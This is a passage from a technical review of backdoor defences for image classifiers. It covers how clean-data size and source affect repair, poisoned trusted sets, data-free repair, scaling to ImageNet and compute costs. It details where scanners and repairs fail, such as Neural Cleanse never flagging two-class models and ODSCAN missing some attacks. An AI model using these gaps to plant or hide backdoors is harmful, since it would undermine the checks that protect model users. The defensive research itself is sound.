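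Fine-tuning methods degraded most when clean data was scarce. As the clean set shrank, FT-SAM and NAD lost considerably more accuracy, and the repaired models labelled fewer triggered images correctly. SAU showed the same declines, but they were smaller. Most pruning methods were steadier. ANP, for example, kept its accuracy with two images per class, although its median ASR rose.

Dunnett and colleagues blame overfitting. Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the network to fit 20 images, even if that worsens performance on the rest of the task. ANP learns only one value per channel, so it has far less freedom to overfit to a few images.

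A small set is also harder to divide between repairing the model and choosing the method's settings, and the defender has no trigger to test those settings against. To get one, Lukas and Kerschbaum used the trusted images to plant a BadNets backdoor of their own, then searched for the settings that removed it best. But the trigger in that backdoor is a small patch, and settings that suit it may not suit other triggers.

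Later results also show that too little clean data lowers accuracy before it stops a repair from removing the backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues tried their method with 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data and reduced the ASR to nearly zero each time, but with 1% of GTSRB, accuracy fell from 94% to 70%. In *NT-ML* (2025), only one combination of attack and defence had accuracy below 80% with a 5% clean set, an improvement on the results with 1%. The differences between defences also narrowed as the set grew. Clean-label attacks caused most of the worst failures.

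*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (Amula et al., 2025) may be an exception. In tests with three attacks, varying the amount of clean data barely changed accuracy or ASR.

The number of images per class seems a better guide than the percentage of the dataset. One per cent of CIFAR-10 gives 50 images per class, which was enough for pivotal tuning. One per cent of ImageNet gives 13, which was too few, while 32 was enough. One per cent of GTSRB gives about nine, and accuracy fell by 24 points when Iwahana and colleagues used that amount. The methods and attacks differ, so these figures do not give an exact threshold, but a defender with fewer than ten images per class should expect fine-tuning to damage the model.

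The amount of clean data also matters in object detection. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that cutting the clean set from 5% to 1.25% raised the median attack success rate on one dataset from 16% to 27%.

Defences that don't change the model's weights can work with less clean data. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) describes a method that uses clean images to estimate normal internal activity, then corrects the model's activity while it processes a triggered input. For most attacks on CIFAR-10, results levelled off at about ten clean images. However, the method needs a separate filter to identify triggered inputs, and the backdoor remains in the model.

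### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Two clean sets of the same size can give very different results. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, fixed the size at 5% and varied the source of the images. They tested seven repair methods against seven attacks and ran each experiment five times.

Their "seen" set contained clean images from the model's training data. They picked these with perfect knowledge of which training images were poisoned, so this set represents the best case for a defender who filters the training data. A second set came from the same original collection but was held out of training. They also used images from generative models, images with altered brightness and, for CIFAR-10, ImageNet photographs shrunk to the right size.

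With every repair method, images the model had seen in training preserved accuracy best, but they sometimes left the backdoor in place. Plain fine-tuning on seen images did poorly against the Blended attack, and unseen images worked better. When seen images already repaired the model well, switching to unseen ones could unpredictably raise or lower the attack success rate.

This is probably because images that the model already fits barely change its weights, which preserves both the ordinary task and the backdoor. Plain fine-tuning stalls for the same reason. Unfamiliar images produce larger losses and change the weights more, which can break the backdoor but can also damage features that the model needs for its ordinary task.

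Clean accuracy after repairing a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 shows how large the damage can be. The figures are percentages.

| Source of clean images | ANP | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the original collection | 89.0 | 88.7 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Altered brightness | 86.9 | 88.2 | 89.7 | 87.6 |
| Synthetic | 88.4 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| External | 82.7 | 76.4 | 79.7 | 79.9 |

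The ASR was below 4% in all of these cases, so the unfamiliar images helped little against this easy attack. Accuracy after plain fine-tuning was 12 points lower with external photographs than with held-back images, and accuracy after ANP was about six points lower. Wei and colleagues suggest that pruning methods are less sensitive because they change less of the model. Synthetic images were a reasonable substitute on CIFAR-10, but results on the other datasets they tested were less encouraging.

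Much of the research on repair uses images the model saw in training, including, according to Wei and colleagues, the original papers on ANP, NAD, FT-SAM and SAU. Someone who downloads a model trained on private data doesn't have those images and must use held-back, synthetic or external ones. Their repaired model will probably be less accurate than the published figures suggest, but they may be able to remove some backdoors that the published repairs could not.

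### Guided input calibration

Wei and colleagues propose to correct unfamiliar images before using them in a repair. Guided input calibration keeps the backdoored model fixed and adds a small change ε to each image x, chosen so that the model becomes more confident in the image's true label y:

minimise over ε: L(f(x + ε), y), with no pixel changing by more than 0.1

This reverses the usual adversarial example, because the change makes the correct answer easier to reach. Each search starts with no change and takes 100 steps. The defender can then run any repair method on the adjusted images.

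On CIFAR-10 with external photographs and a BadNets backdoor, calibration raised accuracy from 76.4% to 85.1% after plain fine-tuning and from 79.7% to 87.0% after FT-SAM. Accuracy after SAU and after ANP rose by about four points each. With held-back images, which already resembled the training data, accuracy rose by about one point at most. Across six attacks, calibration with external photographs changed the attack success rate after FT-SAM by no more than 0.7 points, usually increasing it. Bringing the images closer to the training data reduces the weight movement that helps to remove backdoors.

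Calibration can't make up for a clean set that is too different from the real task. Wei and colleagues repaired models trained on TinyImageNet using synthetic images. The BadNets model had 15% accuracy after FT-SAM and 40% after calibration. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* that an unrepaired model with the same type of backdoor scores about 56%, which is about 16 points higher, and few owners would accept a loss that large.

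Wei and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a model with two classes. Let φ(x) be the list of numbers entering the final layer, W the final layer's weights, and M the largest length that φ can have. If the adjusted image and some training image x′ both receive probability p for a class, then

‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x′)‖² ≤ 4M² − (4/‖W‖²) × (log((1 − p)/p))²

If the probabilities are equal, both lists have the same component along W. As that component approaches its maximum, the lists can differ less in other directions. At p = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so the inequality allows any two images. The theorem requires the two lists to be similar only when confidence is close to the model's maximum.

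The theorem also applies when the model confidently labels a cat image stamped with the trigger as "airplane", so it can't prove that an adjusted image is free of the trigger. Adding something like the trigger to an image of a real airplane is one way to raise the model's confidence in the correct label, and fine-tuning on such images could reinforce the backdoor. The pixel limit rules out a white square but not every faint pattern. Wei and colleagues checked the adjusted images and found no sign of poison, even for attacks that make small changes.

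### Poison in the trusted set

All these results assume that the trusted images are clean. A defender who trained on data from the internet might draw the trusted set from the same poisoned pool. In the CIFAR-10 example, with a poisoning rate of 1%, a random sample of 500 training images would contain five stamped ones on average. The chance of getting none is about 0.7%.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured how much contamination a defence can tolerate in its trusted data. They tested two repair methods, using 1,000 GTSRB images, on a BadNets backdoor with an ASR of 97%. I-BAU reduced the ASR to 13% with a fully clean set, but only to 82% when eight of the 1,000 images were poisoned. Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR to 19% with a clean set and to 63% when 30 images were poisoned.

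Even a small amount of poison matters because each stamped image is labeled "airplane", so fine-tuning on it trains the backdoor directly. The clean images don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't teach the model to ignore it. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse also train on images that carry a reconstructed trigger and keep their true labels, which should counteract the poison. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is more fragile than Neural Cleanse because it adds its reconstructed trigger to fewer images.

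Scanning and filtering methods can be just as fragile. A filter that looks for unusual frequencies in images caught 99.95% of poisoned examples when it had 100 clean images for reference, but only 3% when one of the 100 was poisoned. Guessing would be expected to catch 50%, which suggests that the filter had learned to treat the trigger as normal.

Checking the images by hand helps against some attacks. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professional annotators and gave each 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. When the attacker had changed both the image and its label, annotators missed an average of 11% of the poisoned images. When the attacker had changed only the image, they missed more than 86%, which is hardly better than guessing. They also rejected 9% of the clean images.

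An annotator who misses 11 of 100 poisoned images and keeps about 820 of the 900 clean ones produces a set that is 1.3% poisoned, more than the 0.8% that defeated I-BAU. If only 1% of the original images were poisoned, the same error rates would leave about one poisoned image in 1,000, so inspection may be adequate against lightly poisoned data with false labels. Larger photographs might also be easier to check than CIFAR-10's, which are 32 pixels wide.

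### Selecting clean images from a poisoned pool

Automatically selecting a small clean subset has an advantage over filtering a whole dataset, because the defender can discard anything doubtful. But when Zeng and colleagues tested five existing methods that rank images by how unusual they look, several often selected more poisoned images than random selection would.

Their own method, Meta-Sift, relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean images will make large errors on poisoned ones. For example, a model trained on correctly labelled cats and airplanes will give a low probability to the label "airplane" for a stamped cat. If the defender leaves out some ordinary images and trains on the rest, the model should still do well on the images left out, because most of its training images are clean. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the split that makes the error on the left-out images as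 large as possible.

Testing every split is impossible, so the method gives each image i a weight v between 0 and 1 and solves two linked problems:

maximise over v: Σ (1 − vᵢ) × L(θ, zᵢ), where θ minimises Σ vᵢ × L(θ, zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is an image with its label and θ is the model's weights. The inner problem trains a model mainly on images with high v, and the outer problem raises the loss on images with low v. A small second network computes each image's v from its loss, which avoids searching for tens of thousands of separate values. The method trains several such pairs of networks, applies them to randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the images, averages the results, and selects the images with the highest v in each class.

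Meta-Sift selected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with no poisoned images among them in all twelve attack settings that Zeng and colleagues tried, and did equally well on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. I-BAU worked about as well with images selected this way as with a truly clean set, reducing the ASR of a BadNets backdoor on GTSRB to 11%. Larger selections are less reliable. Against a clean-label attack on GTSRB, precision did not drop until the selection exceeded about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data.

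The method requires most of the images in each class to be clean. Otherwise, the optimisation could just as well select the poisoned images and leave out the clean ones, since a model trained on either group may make large errors on the other. This requirement is usually met at realistic poisoning rates, but an attacker who supplies most of the examples of a rare class could break it, and the defender could not tell from the data alone.

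*PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) relies on the backdoored model to select the data for its own repair. It computes the model's loss on every training image and keeps the images with the lowest loss in each class. It uses these images to cap unusually high activity inside the model, then fine-tunes the final layer.

The reasoning is circular, because the attacker trained the model to be confident about stamped images too, so a stamped cat labelled "airplane" should have a low loss. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier research showing that poisoned images often have a lower loss than clean ones early in training, and one of the methods they tested avoids low-loss images for this reason.

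PAD-FT nevertheless reduced the ASR of three attacks from over 93% to between 7% and 9% with 2,500 selected images, on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning. Accuracy fell by an average of seven points. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of selected images from 1,000 to 6,000, the ASR fell and then rose. They attribute the rise to more poison entering the set. A defender without the trigger can't measure the ASR to find that turning point, so would have to guess how many images to keep.

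Selection also affects the kind of data available for repair. Both methods pick from the model's own training images, and PAD-FT picks the ones the model already fits best. The results of Wei and colleagues suggest that plain fine-tuning on such images preserves accuracy but does little to remove a backdoor. This may be why PAD-FT needs the activity caps as well as fine-tuning.

A defender without trusted data can use an outside model to find clean images. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP to separate clean from poisoned training images. In its comparison, a defence succeeds if the attack success rate (ASR) is 20% or less. Existing methods with a 5% clean set succeeded 23 times, while methods that used CLIP to sort the poisoned data succeeded 25 times with a tenth of that data and 35 times with all of it. However, the defender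 has to trust CLIP, and Lukas and Kerschbaum showed that CLIP models can have backdoors too.

Any method of selecting clean images from the training data requires access to that data, so a defender who has only a downloaded model must find them elsewhere or do without.

### Repair without data

Some methods need images but not labels. Dunnett and colleagues describe one, BCU, that resets part of a copy of the model and trains the copy to reproduce the original's predictions. Any images of the right size will do, even unrelated ones. The copy is meant to learn the original's ordinary abilities but not the link between trigger and target class, because ordinary images don't activate that link. Dunnett and colleagues did not test BCU in their experiments.

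The method that Lin and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025 uses no real images. It feeds random noise with random labels into the backdoored model and adjusts the weights for 20 steps to raise the loss. It then measures how much each channel's weights have changed and deletes the channels that changed most. Lin and colleagues found that these tend to be the channels that change most when a model unlearns poisoned images.

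Pruning removes the backdoor but can greatly reduce the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after pruning was 85% for a BadNets model but only 41% for a model with triggers tailored to each image. Fine-tuning would normally restore the lost accuracy, but it requires data, so Lin and colleagues instead combine the pruned model with the original backdoored one.

They do this with optimal transport, a mathematical way to find the cheapest means of moving material between two sets of places. For each layer, it solves

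minimise over T: Σ Tᵢⱼ × Cᵢⱼ

where Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the weights of channel i in the pruned model and channel j in the original, and Tᵢⱼ is the amount moved from i to j. Each remaining channel supplies an equal amount. Each original channel receives an amount in proportion to how much its weights changed during the noise step. The channels most suspected of serving the backdoor therefore receive the most material from channels that survived pruning.

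The final model is a weighted average:

repaired weights = λ × transported weights + (1 − λ) × original weights

Averaging without the transport step preserved accuracy but left much of the backdoor in place. On the BadNets model it gave an ASR of 81%, compared with 1% for the full method. Lin and colleagues describe the process as diluting the backdoor, and argue that it harms the ordinary task less than it harms the backdoor because a backdoor occupies fewer channels.

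One paper's data-free method lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 93.7 points and accuracy by an average of 3.0 across 16 combinations of attack and dataset. These covered seven attacks on CIFAR-10, five on TinyImageNet and four on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10. All 16 repairs met the paper's standard for success, an ASR below 20% and an accuracy loss below ten points. An earlier data-free method, CLP, succeeded in only two cases. With a 5% clean set, ANP succeeded in ten, NAD in nine and I-BAU in five.

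This standard is lenient. Only five of the 16 repairs would meet the one set by Lukas and Kerschbaum, who required an ASR of at most 5% and an accuracy loss of at most two points. Accuracy fell most on CIFAR-10, where repairing the model attacked with image-specific triggers lowered accuracy by 7.6 points and still left an ASR of 9.5%. Pivotal tuning met the stricter standard with 500 images, though against different and mostly lighter attacks. If a defender can collect 50 images per class, the better accuracy seems worth the effort.

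A defender without data also can't adjust the method. The share of channels to delete, the number of noise steps and λ all affect the result. In tests on a BadNets model, Lin and colleagues found that deleting 5% to 25% of the channels worked, as did values of λ from 0.4 to 0.8. Those ranges are wide, but they come from one attack on CIFAR-10. A defender with a different model would need at least a small labelled test set to measure the accuracy lost and decide whether the repaired model is still fit for use.

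## Do defences scale to larger datasets and models, and what do they cost to run?

Researchers have tested most repair methods on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, with images 32 pixels wide and networks small enough to train hundreds of times. Abad and colleagues found a similar pattern in their review of 183 papers from 2018 to 2025. About 73% of the papers used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 20% used ImageNet. Most used three datasets and one to three types of model. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, and only about 5% reported how long the defence took to run.

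The attacks are also old, and none of the five most common in these papers is newer than 2021. Testing on small datasets has continued too. For example, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) compares eleven defences on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and puts its ImageNet results in an appendix.

A defence that works in tests on small problems may depend on something particular to them, such as having thousands of training images per class. It may also be too slow to use on a large model.

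### Sixteen defences on three datasets

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet (which slightly warps the image), AdvDoor (whose trigger is an adversarial perturbation) and Narcissus, a clean-label attack. The poisoning rate ranged from 0.5% to 20%, and some models had no backdoor. They ran every defence with the default settings in its published code.

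The sixteen defences act at different stages. Meta-Sift selects clean images before training. In PDB, the trainer plants a second backdoor to override the attacker's. In Trap and Replace, the trainer tries to confine the backdoor to a small part of the network, then replaces that part. NAD and I-BAU repair finished models, and BadExpert filters inputs while the model is in use.

NAD and PDB did best on the smaller datasets. On MNIST, PDB kept accuracy at about 99% with an attack success rate (ASR) below 10%. On CIFAR-100, both cut the ASR of simple triggers to 1% or less, with accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus was harder to stop, but Trap and Replace offered a tolerable compromise, with an ASR of 22% and accuracy of 53%.

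The results on ImageNet were very different. The table gives percentages averaged over architectures and attacks at a poisoning rate of 1%, except in the first row, which averages over all poisoning rates. For ImageNet, the first row also leaves out AdvDoor and Narcissus, which never exceeded an ASR of 2% there. Failed runs are excluded, so the rows don't all cover the same models. A dash means the defence produced no result.

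| Defence | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ASR | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 74 | 71 | 74 |
| NAD | 65 | 33 | 0.1 | 50 |
| PDB | 65 | 37 | – | – |
| I-BAU | 40 | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Trap and Replace | 55 | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| BadExpert | 82 | 74 | 77 | 57 |
| Meta-Sift | 12 | 23 | 71 | 0.2 |

On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift kept accuracy normal and reduced the attack success rate to near zero. NAD and I-BAU left the models too inaccurate to use. BadExpert preserved accuracy, but the backdoor still worked more than half the time.

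NAD's ASR of 50% on ImageNet is probably unrelated to the backdoor. A model that gives every image the same label has an accuracy of 0.1% on 1,000 classes, and its ASR is 100% if that label is the target class and 0% otherwise. NAD's average ASR was 50% at four of the five poisoning rates, including 0%, and 42.9%, or three sevenths, at the other. Averaging a few ASRs that are each either 0% or 100% can produce these figures.

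Meta-Sift's success on ImageNet is also hard to interpret, because it left only 12% accuracy on CIFAR-100. In its inventors' main tests, it selected 1,000 images. That would be ten per class for CIFAR-100 and one per class for ImageNet, so a shortage of images can't by itself explain the worse result on CIFAR-100. The starting weights may matter more, since a model that already performs well on ImageNet could keep its accuracy with very little further training.

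A defender who has only a finished model can't use Meta-Sift, and none of the repair methods or input filters that Abad and colleagues compared worked on ImageNet. They did not test pivotal tuning, which repaired ResNet-18 on ImageNet with about 32 trusted images per class, though the poisoning was mostly lighter. Repair at this scale therefore seems possible, but a defender can't assume that a method that works well on CIFAR-10 will also work on ImageNet.

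The results also varied by architecture. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut the average attack success rate to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to 51% on the vision transformer. On MNIST, many defences preserved the accuracy of convolutional networks but severely reduced that of the transformer.

Some defences considerably reduced accuracy when there was no backdoor to remove. Clean CIFAR-100 models averaged about 80% accuracy, which fell to 68% after NAD and 40% after I-BAU. This is a serious loss for a defender who repairs every downloaded model as a precaution, since most of those models may be clean.

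### Default settings and consistency

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that using default settings probably understated how well several defences could perform. They still consider default settings the only fair and realistic choice.

This caveat applies more to lost accuracy than to surviving backdoors. A defender who measured accuracy on trusted images would notice that it had fallen to 0.1% and could try a lower learning rate. But the defender can't measure the ASR without the trigger, so has no comparable way to discover that BadExpert's settings are wrong. The complete collapses in accuracy on ImageNet are therefore probably too pessimistic as a guide to practice, while the high ASRs are more realistic.

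NAD's default settings made the model unusable, and the gentler, tuned settings in Lukas and Kerschbaum's ImageNet tests still left at least one backdoor with an ASR of 84% or more. Better settings might therefore not make NAD effective.

To measure how well a defence transfers between datasets, Abad and colleagues define the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). They run the same experiment on each dataset, find the average ASR, and measure how far each dataset's ASR lies from that average:

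MADS = (1 / (E × D)) × Σₑ Σᵢ |ASR(e, i) − mean ASR(e)|

Here E is the number of experiments, D is the number of datasets, and ASR(e, i) is the attack success rate in experiment e on dataset i. Suppose a defence leaves ASRs of 5%, 30% and 85% on three datasets. Their average is 40%, and they differ from it by 35, 10 and 45 points, which average to a score of 30. A lower score means more consistent results across datasets.

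A useless defence can still get a perfect consistency score. If a defence damages every model so badly that it never predicts the target class, the attack success rate is always 0% and the score is zero, the best possible. A defence that does nothing against an attack that always succeeds also scores zero, because the success rate stays at 100%. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the scores closest to zero, but on ImageNet, Trap and Replace left about 15% accuracy, I-BAU left about 2%, and PDB failed completely.

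Such a score would be more useful if it were based on the share of triggered images that the model labels correctly. That share is almost zero for both a ruined model and a model with a working backdoor.

Results from a single run can also be unreliable. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence, using ResNet-18 and a BadNets backdoor. Accuracy was stable across runs for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of those tested. Many of the small differences in published comparisons may therefore be noise.

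### Scanners and unfamiliar models

Backdoor scanning is also sensitive to the dataset and model. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where three well-known scanners fail without an adaptive attacker. They used the small, fixed triggers the scanners were designed for and changed only ordinary features of the task or model.

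They proved that Neural Cleanse can't work on a model with two classes. It uses an anomaly index to decide whether any class's reconstructed trigger is unusually small:

index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median size)

Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger for each class and flags the model if any trigger's anomaly index is above 2. The index is the distance between the trigger's size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. With two classes, the median size lies halfway between the two trigger sizes, so both distances are equal and the index is always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67. Neural Cleanse therefore passes every two-class model, even one that classifies every cat as an airplane when the trigger is present.

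Qiu and colleagues also trained clean and backdoored versions of four large networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The trigger covered only 3.5% of the image and worked more than 99% of the time. Neural Cleanse classified both versions correctly in only one of the eight pairings of network and dataset, VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. It flagged both versions in two pairings and neither in the other five. The triggers it reconstructed looked less like the real one in deeper networks.

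ABS, a scanner that looks for individual channels that can switch a model's prediction, missed a backdoor when the attacker had poisoned about 11% of the training data. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a backdoor rarely depends on only one or a few channels. Pruning faces the same difficulty when clean and backdoor behaviour share channels.

More recent scanners have similar gaps. Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two newer methods, Unicorn and BAN, on ten poisoned models in each setting. The scanners detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks across different architectures but missed Narcissus.

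Reese and colleagues report that many scanners in the TrojAI programme worked well across different architectures and source data, but were extremely sensitive to training settings, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The teams also received example models for each round, sometimes more than 1,000, and put much of their effort into tuning for that round, whereas a defender with one downloaded model has no such examples.

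### What the experiments cost

The 2,798 successful experiments in the comparison by Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing, an average of about an hour and a half each. This average understates how long a typical defence takes on a large model, because it includes the quick runs on MNIST and leaves out Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and every run that timed out.

Compatibility Clustering, AIBD and PDB did not finish within 10 hours in some settings. Several ImageNet runs reached time limits of 10 or 24 hours, and others failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. The study, including preparation and mistakes, used a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

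A defender would run one defence on one model, not thousands. But a run that can't finish in 24 hours on a supercomputer is unlikely to finish on a workstation. A defender who tries several settings, as the default-settings problem suggests they should, also needs compute for each attempt.

Abad and colleagues found that some defences ran faster on clean models than on backdoored ones, while others ran slower, perhaps because the slower ones kept searching for a backdoor that wasn't there. Timing a defence only on backdoored models can therefore give a poor estimate of how long it would take to check a large collection of models.

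### Where the time goes

A defence can take much longer to run if it needs extra models. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), which concerns models made by merging several others, reports times for five repair methods. Four took between 14 and 22 minutes, and SAU was the slowest of these. The fifth, IBVS, took 3 hours and 43 minutes because it needs both clean and backdoored models for comparison.

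Scanners that learn from example models can need far more computing. TopoTrigger, one of the TrojAI methods described by Reese and colleagues, reconstructs candidate triggers and judges them with a classifier trained on example models. Its accuracy rose by about ten points for every tenfold increase in examples. If each example takes an hour to train, going from 100 to 1,000 adds more than 37 days of computing. With a large network that takes a day to train, the same increase adds almost two and a half years.

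Clustering takes a lot of computation on large datasets. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so a method that compares every pair of images makes roughly 650 times as many comparisons. Storing the results can also exhaust a computer's memory. Abad and colleagues attribute the poor scaling of their slowest defences to clustering and repeated optimisation.

Adversarial fine-tuning is slow because it runs a second optimisation for each batch of images. Ordinary fine-tuning makes one forward and backward pass per batch. If the defender first takes ten steps to find a harmful change to the images, each batch needs about eleven passes, and the search accounts for about 91% of the work.

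Measured times are consistent with this estimate. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, generating the altered images took 85% to 99% of the measured time. The slowest of the three object detectors, a transformer called DINO, needed up to 6.15 seconds per batch on an H100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, a thousand batches take about 1.7 hours.

The amount of data matters as much as the method. *GARD* (2026) compares four defences for models like CLIP on a single RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU:

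| Defence | Clean data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | 500,000 image–text pairs | 215 minutes |
| PAR | 500,000 image–text pairs | 148 minutes |
| InverTune | 50,000 images | 93 minutes |
| GARD | 20,000 images | 43 minutes |

GARD is about five times faster than CleanCLIP overall because it uses one twenty-fifth as many examples, although it does more work on each one. Counting the ten passes each method makes through its data, GARD processes about 4,700 examples a minute and CleanCLIP about 23,000. InverTune spends about 80% of its time generating a single adversarial change that works across many images, before it reconstructs a trigger or repairs the model.

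These times are encouraging for anyone who can collect the data. They also show that a large model doesn't necessarily take too long to defend, because a repair can start from what the model has already learned.

### The arithmetic of trigger inversion

The compute needed for trigger inversion grows with the number of classes. The defender doesn't know the target class, so Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, which means 10 searches for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

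A backdoor may affect only one victim class, so a thorough search must check every pair of victim and target classes. With n classes, each victim has n − 1 possible targets, which gives n × (n − 1) searches. Truck to airplane and airplane to truck count separately because they are different attacks.

The table shows the totals and how long they would take at one minute per search. The 19 classes match Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and the 80 match COCO, a standard object detection dataset.

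| Classes | Searches, one per target | Time | Searches, one per pair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 minutes | 90 | 1.5 hours |
| 19 | 19 | 19 minutes | 342 | 5.7 hours |
| 80 | 80 | 1.3 hours | 6,320 | 4.4 days |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 17 hours | 999,000 | 1.9 years |

One minute is only an illustration, and a single search usually takes longer on a larger problem. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that Neural Cleanse took 2.3 seconds per sample on MNIST and 75 seconds on GTSRB. GTSRB has 4.3 times as many classes as MNIST, but the total time was 32 times as long, so each search took about 7.5 times as long. On PubFig, a dataset of celebrity faces, Neural Cleanse took 250 seconds per sample.

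Other measurements are much higher. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites more than eight days for Neural Cleanse to scan a model with 250 classes. That is about 46 minutes per class, and at the same rate ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 32 days. BARBIE, a newer scanner that searches inside the model, needs more than five hours for 200 classes, or at least 90 seconds each. These times all depend on the hardware and the number of images and search steps, so a published time for one model is a poor guide to the time for another.

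Using fewer images reduces the compute each search needs, but it can also make the search fail. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) recommends at least 1,000 images for its inversion method. With 500, the ASR of the reconstructed trigger fell by 5% to 10%, and with 100 it fell by 50% to 60%. On the same kind of model, Neural Cleanse took six hours and a related scanner, Pixel-Backdoor, took eight. Both were slower and less accurate than CLIP-Inspector.

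### Faster scans

A scanner can save time by stopping unpromising searches early. The scanner in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) searches for a trigger for one class at a time and repeatedly chooses which class to work on next. It favours classes whose candidate trigger is already small or is shrinking quickly, but the choice is partly random so that it can return to classes it skipped earlier.

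Reese and colleagues say this reduces scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse. They also show why the randomness and the rate of shrinking matter. In one TrojAI model, the true target's candidate trigger was larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation, so a scanner that kept only the smallest candidates after one round would have discarded it.

Teams in TrojAI had a strong reason to find such savings, because NIST, which ran the tests, started a team's scanner once for each model and stopped the whole run when time ran out. Kulp-McDowall announced in *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020) that teams had 36 hours for 288 image classifiers, or 7.5 minutes per model. NIST's *System Architecture* lists the same 36-hour limit, with one A100 data-centre GPU per run.

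In a later round on object detectors, the time limit was ten minutes per model. Reese and colleagues say that scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours on average, 300 times the limit. ODSCAN, a scanner built for object detectors, finished in a few hundred seconds. It picks a few likely pairs of victim and target class, searches briefly across all the model's possible boxes, and then continues only with the boxes that respond most strongly.

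ODSCAN's speed depends on there being a suitable pair to find. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes attacks that make a detector miss objects of every class or fill the scene with false ones. ODSCAN classified all of these backdoored models as clean, even when the researchers raised the number of search steps from 30 to 100. More computation doesn't help because these attacks lack the kind of pair ODSCAN searches for.

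The fastest new scanners work without reconstructing a trigger. HTell, by Yu and colleagues, examines the model's head, the last part of the network, which turns an internal list of numbers into class scores. They argue that a backdoor enlarges the range of internal values that lead to the target class, so HTell feeds random numbers into the head and checks whether one class responds unusually strongly. It needs no images and takes an average of 12.69 milliseconds per model.

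Yu and colleagues tested HTell on more than 6,000 backdoored models and 700 clean ones, covering 14 architectures and 21 attacks. It caught 99% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the clean ones. HTell would take about three and a half hours to scan a million image classifiers. If all of them were clean, it would wrongly flag about 21,000, and someone would need a slower method to investigate those.

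*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) describes another scanner, DFBScanner, that takes about five milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The main comparison leaves out the time to load the model, which could easily take longer than the scan for a large network.

Such fast methods may not work as well on larger models. The TrojAI teams also developed quick scanners that examine weights, including one that adds up each class's weights in the final layer. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on small models and became much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion needed more compute but stayed more effective as models grew. HTell's tests include vision transformers, which is encouraging, but it is similar enough to the final-layer method that it may have the same weakness.

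Contests with strict time limits don't always produce methods that are both fast and accurate. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a contest that allowed one minute per model on an RTX 4090. The winner classified 79% of models correctly and the runner-up 78%, although the models were trained on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### One-off costs, running costs and retraining

A defender runs a repair or scan once per model, but an input filter or cleaner must run on every image. Over many images, a slow repair may therefore take less total computing time than a fast filter.

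Some input cleaners are also slow. ZIP removes possible triggers from each picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which requires repeated passes through a second network. *Kill it with FIRE* reports that ZIP takes about 1.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. FIRE, which corrects the classifier's internal activity instead, takes 12 to 15 milliseconds after about 0.2 seconds of preparation.

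To process a million images a day, one at a time, ZIP would need about 16 days of computing for each day's images, so the service would need at least 17 machines. FIRE would need less than four hours. *BDFirewall* (2025) also attributes the delay to repeated diffusion, and describes an alternative up to 111 times faster than the best competing method it tested, especially when processing many images together.

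In the 22 minutes that the SAU repair takes, ZIP could process about 940 images and FIRE about 100,000. The comparison is rough because the hardware and models differ, but a busy service would quickly pass either total. Filtering makes more sense for a model that handles few images or one that the defender can't change.

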